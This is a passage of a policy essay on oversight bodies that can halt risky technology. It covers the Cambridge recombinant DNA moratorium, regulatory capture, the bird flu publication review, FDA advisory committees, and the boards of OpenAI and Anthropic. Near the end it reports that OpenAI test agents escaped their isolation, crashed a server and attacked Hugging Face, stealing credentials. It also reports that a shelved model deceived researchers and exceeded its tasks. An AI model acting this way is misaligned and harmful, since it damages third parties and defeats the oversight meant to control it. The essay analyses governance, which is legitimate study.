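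It also helped that there were few laboratories. Two universities did the research, and both already had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their grants. Frontier AI is also fairly concentrated, since only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and the enormous data centres they need are difficult to hide. Gene splicing was easier to conceal. One councillor, Barbara Ackermann, opposed a ban partly because she thought it would lead scientists to do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. But AI companies pay for their own research, so a government cannot control them by attaching conditions to grants, and some of them are in China.

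The moratorium also did little harm to the universities. Harvard's laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, months after the moratorium ended, so Harvard lost almost nothing. MIT had P3 laboratories waiting and lost time, but neither university was losing sales, and less hazardous experiments continued throughout. A seven-month halt to training frontier models would cost the companies a great deal of money and might let a rival overtake them. They would have strong reasons to fight it in court or to use the months to influence the reviewers. A review could begin before a company was ready to train its next model, much as the Cambridge review began before Harvard's laboratory was finished, but only if the company announced its plans early enough.

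The value of a pause also depends on what people can learn during it. Biologists could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and the test did not require creating the disease they feared. Researchers can test today's AI models for dangerous behaviour, but a more capable model may behave differently, and nobody can safely build a superintelligence to see whether it escapes control. In seven months, eight residents might come to understand the disagreement without anyone being able to settle it.

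Finally, the experts argued in public. Some of the laboratory's strongest critics were tenured professors at the university that wanted to build it, and Park and Thacher thought the board could not have been so independent without them. Frontier AI also has prominent critics, including current and former employees of the companies, but they may not be free to discuss confidential test results. The Cambridge board could only ask for laboratory plans and committee reports from the universities, which had good reason to cooperate with the city. A board reviewing frontier models would need the legal power to demand test results, and employees who disputed the company's interpretation of them would need protection.

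## Expert committees that vote on risk: the bird flu papers and the drug aducanumab

Cambridge's city manager kept biologists off the review board because he doubted he could find any who were both knowledgeable and undecided. Most governments appoint specialists instead. Experts need less preparation than residents, but they often share training, funders and colleagues with the people whose work they review. One American committee of this kind voted in 2012 on whether journals should publish research on bird flu, and another voted in 2020 on a drug for Alzheimer's disease. After both decisions, critics said the people under review had improperly obtained the outcome they wanted.

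### How an industry can capture its regulator

They complained of regulatory capture, which Carpenter and Moss (2014) define in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* as an industry deliberately and repeatedly shaping the rules that govern it, or their enforcement, to its own advantage and at the public's expense. Other groups, such as trade unions or scientists, can capture a regulator in the same way.

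In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the best-known case that capture is normal. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His argument starts from the same point as Downs's account of rational ignorance. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, while the refiners had a great deal to gain and could offer politicians money and votes. Stigler thought voters would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but that voting on every such issue would be far too expensive.

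Part of Stigler's evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railways over short distances, so they threatened railways most in states where the average rail haul was short. Those states tended to set stricter limits. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

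An industry can gain influence over a regulator or review body by several routes:

- Whoever appoints the members can choose people who already agree with the industry.
- Reviewers often depend on the company for information, because it ran the tests and knows the product best. Committees inside AI companies have the same problem.
- The industry may pay for the review or for the members' own research. Fees from drug companies cover more than half the cost of American drug regulation.
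- Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason not to offend it.
- Whoever sets the agenda decides which question the members answer and which speakers they hear.
- Officials who work closely with an industry for years may come to share its outlook, without any bribe or threat. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture.

### Telling capture from a decision one dislikes

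People who lose an argument before a regulator can nearly always find a company that gained from the result. Stigler thought that looking at who gained was a good way to discover a law's real purpose. Carpenter and Moss disagree, because almost any regulation, including regulation that serves the public well, makes somebody better off.

They also warn against relying on a telling quotation. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it is only one lawyer's prediction.

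Carpenter and Moss want three things from anyone who alleges capture:

1. An account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Evidence that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The first is harder to show than it looks because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, a claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Writing in the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed as a measure of the public interest. The third often cannot be shown for lack of documents, especially where officials and companies think alike. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because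 they think false accusations are currently much more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace the agency. The distinction matters because people who detect some industry influence often conclude that the whole body is worthless.

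### The biosecurity board changes its advice

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might gain the ability to spread between mammals. The virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether publishing the work could help someone start a pandemic.

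In December the board unanimously advised the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to a press statement from NSABB (2012), the board's advice went to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary, who then consulted the rest of the government. The board could not compel the journals to follow its advice, but they chose to wait before publishing.

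Pressure to reconsider grew quickly. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, made up mostly of flu specialists, favoured full publication. The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* reports that on 29 February Anthony Fauci announced that the government would ask the board to look again. Fauci headed the NIH institute that had helped fund both studies.

By the time the board met in private on 29 and 30 March, the scientists had presented unpublished data, clarified some of their claims and revised both papers (NSABB 2012). Members voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

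### A member's complaint

On 12 April Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported. He had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes the letter's main charge, that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP is the news service of Osterholm's centre, but other outlets quoted the same passage. Osterholm also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

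Patterson replied on 25 April that officials had been interested in the board's advice but had no "right answer" in mind. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* adds that Patterson thought Osterholm had misunderstood the board's task, which was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals.

The arrangement was certainly poor. The NIH had helped to pay for the research, ran the board's office and organised the meeting, so an agency with an interest in publication decided what the members would hear. Swaying a few members would have been enough to decide the result. If four of the twelve who favoured Fouchier's paper had voted the other way, the board would have opposed publication by 10 to 8.

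But this evidence shows opportunity and motive, which do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. The board's advice did move towards what the researchers wanted, but there were respectable reasons for the change. The papers had changed, and there were new data. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them to track the virus. A new federal policy on reviewing research with dangerous uses may also have reassured some members. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the policy to the day the meeting opened. Even Osterholm thought one of the papers should now be published in full.

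It was also unclear which decision would serve the public, because publishing the details might help a terrorist and withholding them might slow people watching for the next pandemic. The meeting was closed, so an outsider cannot easily check whether the speakers covered both risks fairly. The NIH could have avoided much of the suspicion by letting members who had doubts invite some of the speakers, much as South Korea's reactor commission let each side write its own chapter of the briefing.

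The board's larger handicap was that it saw the papers only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described the results at a conference. The new policy moved some of the review to the earlier stage when agencies decide what to fund. A committee that first sees an AI model after training has a similar problem. It can still advise the company not to release the model, but the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

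### Aducanumab: no votes for the main evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. For difficult cases it can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists, who usually meet and vote in public. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Aducanumab, which the company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent analysis predicted they would fail. When more data came in, one trial seemed to show a small benefit at the highest dose, while the other showed none. Biogen and the FDA examined the results together for a year, and Biogen applied for approval in July 2020.

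The committee met on 6 November 2020, and its eleven voting members answered four questions:

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the favourable trial, taken alone, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
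| Considering everything, can the favourable trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. For aducanumab, the measurement was the amount of plaque.

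*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, reports that the FDA never asked its advisory committee about accelerated approval. At the November meeting, Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, had said that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for effectiveness. So the FDA overruled the committee in substance, but by deciding a question the members had never discussed. Of the questions they were asked, the third came closest to it, and six of the eleven members were uncertain even about that one.

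Three committee members resigned within days of aducanumab's approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

### What the investigators found

Staff of the two House committees investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year before the application. The true number is unknown because the FDA had no official record of at least 66 calls and exchanges. Biogen kept the minutes for many of the joint meetings.

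The FDA and a drug's maker normally write separate briefing documents for the advisory committee, so that members can compare them. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the agency's responses in advance. FDA staff once asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section.

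The FDA's statisticians doubted that the drug worked. After they raised concerns, their colleagues stopped inviting them to the working group with Biogen in about October 2019. They first saw the joint briefing two or three days before their comments were due. They still presented their doubts at the meeting, where the FDA was "seemingly at odds with itself", according to Alzforum. The committee members heard both views and sided with the statisticians despite the slanted briefing.

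The FDA turned to accelerated approval after the advisory committee had met. On 7 April 2021, a council of the FDA's own experts advised against ordinary approval. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval. The head of the statistics office still objected that the evidence did not support approval of any kind. The FDA's 2018 guidance said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that a change in amyloid would predict a benefit. The agency replied that trials of three amyloid drugs had since strengthened the evidence, and that some of those data were not available when the committee met in November.

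Eight days before the approval, an internal FDA review concluded that the early contacts with Biogen were appropriate but the joint briefing was not. After the House report came out, the FDA told ABC News that it had based the decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and was already changing its procedures.

### Was the FDA captured?

The case for regulatory capture is much stronger for aducanumab than for the bird flu dispute, because there are documents. If the public interest is what the law requires, the FDA had to decide whether reducing plaque was reasonably likely to slow patients' decline. Its answer was no in 2018 and yes in 2021, and Biogen needed a yes. Biogen's internal papers described a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators" and estimated that annual sales could peak at $18 billion.

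The evidence about intent is less clear. Companies are supposed to consult the FDA, and Dunn himself suggested the first formal meeting after the trials had stopped. FDA officials also proposed a label covering everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Some of Biogen's team leaders worried privately that this broad label would damage the company's credibility, but the company accepted it and asked for a narrower one only after a public outcry.

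A shared outlook explains this better than pressure from Biogen does. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, no existing drug slowed it, and Dunn thought that one of the trials might be "a home run". Officials who badly want a treatment may help a company without being pressured. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that is capture only if Biogen deliberately encouraged the attitude to profit at the public's expense, which the House investigators did not establish.

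Biogen gained little from the approval. It priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for the drug, and Biogen earned $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and stopping the confirmatory trial. A year later the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's.

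The committee did not get the decision it voted for, but it may have influenced what happened next. Its public votes gave doctors and insurers a good reason to be sceptical of the drug, which they could not have learned from a confidential committee.

Later evidence partly supports the FDA's 2021 approval by making the theory behind it more plausible. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, and advisory committees endorsed both unanimously. But these results don't show that aducanumab worked, which was the question the committee had answered.

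### How often the FDA follows its committees

Disagreements like this one are unusual. RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* summarises a study by Daval and colleagues of advisory committee votes between 2010 and 2021. The FDA followed 262 of 298 recommendations, or 88%. When a committee supported a drug's first approval, the FDA agreed in 142 of 147 cases.

The FDA followed negative votes less often than positive ones. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* quotes Daval as saying that the FDA declined to approve 67% of drugs after a negative vote. It therefore approved about a third of the drugs a committee had opposed, compared with 97% of those a committee had supported. Some approvals of opposed drugs may have followed new trials, so they need not all count as defiance.

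A high rate of agreement does not show how much influence the committees have. The members read documents that the company and the FDA's staff wrote, so they and the agency would often reach the same conclusion even without a vote. Shared evidence also limits the jury theorem. Measuring the committees' influence would require knowing the FDA's plans before each meeting.

The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee, so it can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it, even if it follows nearly all the advice it receives. It has been sending fewer drugs to committees. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% in 2021.

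### Why the order of voting matters

Until about 2007, members of FDA committees often voted aloud, one after another. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, partly because it worried that early votes would sway later ones. After voting, each member now states their vote and explains it for the record.

Economists call the danger herding, and it can arise even if every member is honest and sensible. Suppose eleven members vote in turn on a drug, and each has formed a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. If the first two vote yes, the third has good reason to vote yes too, whatever their own opinion, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth member learns nothing from the third vote and so is in the same position, as is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

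| Eleven members, each right 70% of the time | Majority is wrong | Vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| All vote at once | 8% | 2% |
| Vote aloud in turn and herd as described | 16% | 58% |

Herding doubles the chance of a mistake in this example because the group often relies on just two opinions. It also makes the result look far more convincing than it is. An 11–0 vote would be overwhelming evidence if the members had voted independently, but here it may mean only that the first two agreed.

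Real committees are less extreme. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord fitted a statistical model to FDA committee votes from before and after the switch to simultaneous voting. They estimated that many members were willing to follow earlier votes against their own judgment, but that this changed only a modest share of votes. Members have usually argued for hours before they vote, so they know roughly what the others think under either system. Simultaneous voting cannot undo any herding during the discussion, but it is still worth having because it takes almost no effort. A committee that votes on the release of an AI model could adopt it, and could also collect written opinions before anyone speaks.

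### Fewer meetings in 2025, new members in 2026

Under Marty Makary, who became FDA commissioner in 2025, the committees met far less often. The National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* counts 14 meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024. In September the FDA decided to phase out committee meetings on individual drugs, which it considered time-consuming, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Makary had taken the opposite view before joining the agency, calling the FDA's failure to consult its vaccine committee in 2022 "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

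The FDA also disagreed with its committees more often in 2025. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies in which the agency went against three of seven recommendations that year, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals after a negative vote. With so few cases, three or more disagreements would happen by chance about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16%.

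To reduce industry influence, Makary moved in April 2025 to take committee seats away from drug company employees, though they could still attend meetings, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. These employees had no vote on drugs, so the change probably made little difference to the results.

Meetings resumed in April 2026 after a gap of nine months, and Makary resigned in May. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees, but one of the first important meetings led to new complaints about who sat on them. The committee considered whether pharmacies that mix medicines for individual patients should be free to use seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing and weight loss. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had called himself a "big fan" of peptides.

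In June the FDA added eight members to the committee, many of whom reportedly had ties to prescribing or promoting peptides (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) counted seven members with links to peptide businesses. The FDA's scientists opposed all seven substances. On 23 and 24 July the committee backed six in close votes (Mintz, *FDA’s Advisory Committee Votes on Peptides*, 2026). According to AJMC (2026), the panel had rarely, if ever, voted against the staff's written advice before.

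The votes were close enough that eight new members could easily have changed the results. Membership also varied by topic. FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee (PCAC) Meeting* (2026) lists temporary members who could vote on only some of the substances. This is a normal way to bring in specialists, but it gives whoever draws up the list another way to affect a close vote.

The appointments are better evidence of capture than anything in the bird flu case, because people with a commercial interest in the answer had a vote. They don't prove it, since Kennedy's own enthusiasm might explain them without any help from peptide businesses. The agency approved aducanumab despite the objections of its outside experts, whereas the outside panel on peptides overrode the advice of the agency's scientists. Having two separate bodies is useful because one may resist when the other does not, provided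 that the same person cannot reshape both.

The peptide votes have no legal effect yet. Before pharmacies may use the substances, the FDA must decide whether to accept the votes, then publish a proposed rule and take public comments. In September the agency began recruiting new members and consumer representatives for every committee with vacancies (FDA, 2026). Diamantas, who started that effort, has since resigned, effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over, so the agency's third leader of the year will be responsible for both the peptide decision and the choice of new members.

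## Boards and safety committees inside AI companies

No American agency has to approve a frontier AI model the way the FDA has to approve a drug before a company can sell it, so the people with the clearest formal power to stop a model sit on the boards and committees of the company that built it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some of this power to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit. OpenAI has a non-profit parent with a safety committee, and Anthropic has a trust that chooses most of its directors.

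### November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and investors had no vote. By November 2023 the board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: the chief executive Sam Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

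On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders, a majority of the six-member board, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out only just before the public did.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his replacement. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.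 Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new members.

The directors could have held out and let the company collapse, which Toner reportedly told executives could be consistent with its mission. But a collapse would hardly have slowed AI development, because most of the researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and already had rights to much of its technology. Unlike the nuclear bans that lasted, the directors' decision had no government to enforce it.

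The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They attributed the vote to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. He then rejoined the board.

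Toner gave a different emphasis two months later, saying on a podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors can lose trust in someone over what he tells them about safety without objecting to any particular product. The people who commissioned the inquiry had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

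The directors were not trying to block a model, so the crisis is only indirect evidence about whether a board could block one. A vote to delay one release would probably meet less resistance, since the staff would keep their chief executive and most of the value of their shares. But if the model were worth tens of billions of dollars, the same employees and investors would have much the same reasons to oppose the delay.

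### What two attorneys general secured

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities connected with their states, so OpenAI needed both not to object. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

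The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main conditions:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, for as long as it keeps a special class of shares. Only the non-profit's own board can decide to give those shares up.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
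- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit's board, has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the business's board meetings but not sit on that board.
- The non-profit must tell the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

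Either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. In 2023, no outside official had promised to watch over the directors' powers, so the new arrangement is stronger in this respect.

The two boards are less separate than the conditions suggest. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who had criticised the restructuring, pointed out that every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. The agreement required a second non-profit-only director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. In July it had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

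When the attorneys general announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). He overlooked the board's failed attempt to do so in November 2023. Kolter has since given stronger evidence against Weissman's view. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice, and had delayed others by asking for more data. He said that there had been no pushback, but that may be because the committee asked for little. It is unclear which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

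### An accident before release

Kolter testified on 12 May. That day, according to Not For Private Gain's account, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to communicate on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board that month but did not understand its significance. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

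About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The agents did this during testing, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers also got involved too late. OpenAI's committee also oversees how the company develops models, and its right of approval might cover a decision to resume a dangerous test. But the contract that defines this right is secret, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

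The committee may also be too small for the job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. They may have had staff that was not publicly disclosed, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit is "a grantmaking organization" and that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If so, the committee depends on the people it oversees to tell it what has gone wrong, as FDA committees depend on the drug's maker and the agency's staff.

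### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, giving OpenAI's explanation for the decision, which suggests that management made it and the safety committee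 did not have to overrule anyone.

This is good evidence that a frontier AI company will sometimes give up a product because of its own alignment tests. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new model to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for its decision as well. The case does not show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

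OpenAI's conduct a few weeks earlier was more mixed. It paused some training and testing when Astra approached the level of hacking ability classed as "critical" in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards before any model reached that level, but OpenAI had not written them in time and was working them out as it went.

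David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew the evidence far better than an outsider could, but his resignation cannot show whether most of his colleagues agreed.

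In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean several dozen people or most of the staff. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

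Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The OpenAI committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not apply to those models. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack supports this.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no non-profit parent. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they may consider money when making safety decisions.

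Experts told the Associated Press that this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the advantage of being a public benefit corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused, because the law would have allowed, though not required, them to put the public first.

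The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give Anthropic directors who will use that freedom well. It holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share pays nothing, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October the trust had filled four of its five seats: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative (chair), national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

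Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a model release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the IPO filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a release was dangerous, they could advise against it. To stop it, they would have to persuade their chosen directors to overrule management, or replace those directors with others who would. That might work in a disagreement lasting months, but a release decision may take only days.

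The trust's majority also depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. Ordinary stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors with preferred shares had elected one director, and the trust had the right to elect four. One of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, which left three directors on each side. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote. So for about five months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, although the trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

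### Who can overrule the trustees

Since 2023, Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. A paper described in Fortune (2026) calls the provision a "kill switch" for investors but still rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not judge how easily stockholders could use this power.

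Just before its share offering, Anthropic was to issue one Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors hold the other 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, however, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

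Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have votes on a few specified matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. OpenAI's staff effectively overruled their board in 2023 without any legal right to do so, so Anthropic may only have formalized a power that employees of an AI company already have. This power may also protect the company from trustees who act foolishly. But the trust was supposed to give oversight to people with no money at stake, and each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of the total.

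| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a release | Management, the business's board, the Safety and Security Committee | Management, the board |
| Who chooses the directors of the business | The non-profit's board | The trust (a majority) and the founders (normally the rest) |
| Who chooses those people | The non-profit's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors, and the founders chose themselves |
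| What directors weigh in a safety decision | The mission only | Stockholders, people affected and the mission |
| Who can remove the safeguard | The non-profit's board, after notice to the attorney general | Founders and employees together, by Mowshowitz's reading |

OpenAI's safeguards look stronger on paper because they include a committee that can stop a release and officials who can go to court. These safeguards may not last, however. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement before selling shares to the public.

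### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which would bring in people who do not answer to either board. An evaluator who only tests a finished model before release would miss an accident like the one at Hugging Face. An evaluator working inside the company could also watch training and internal use.

Landemore and Tang object that companies hire these evaluators and define the thresholds they apply. Anthropic has a partial answer. By Landemore and Tang's account, Amodei also spoke of "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits, which would mean that no company set its own. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's filing commits it to embedded evaluators but treats the rest of a slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already be stricter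 than the company's thresholds. These replies address who sets the limits, at least if the industry or governments ever agree on some, but not who chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end their access.

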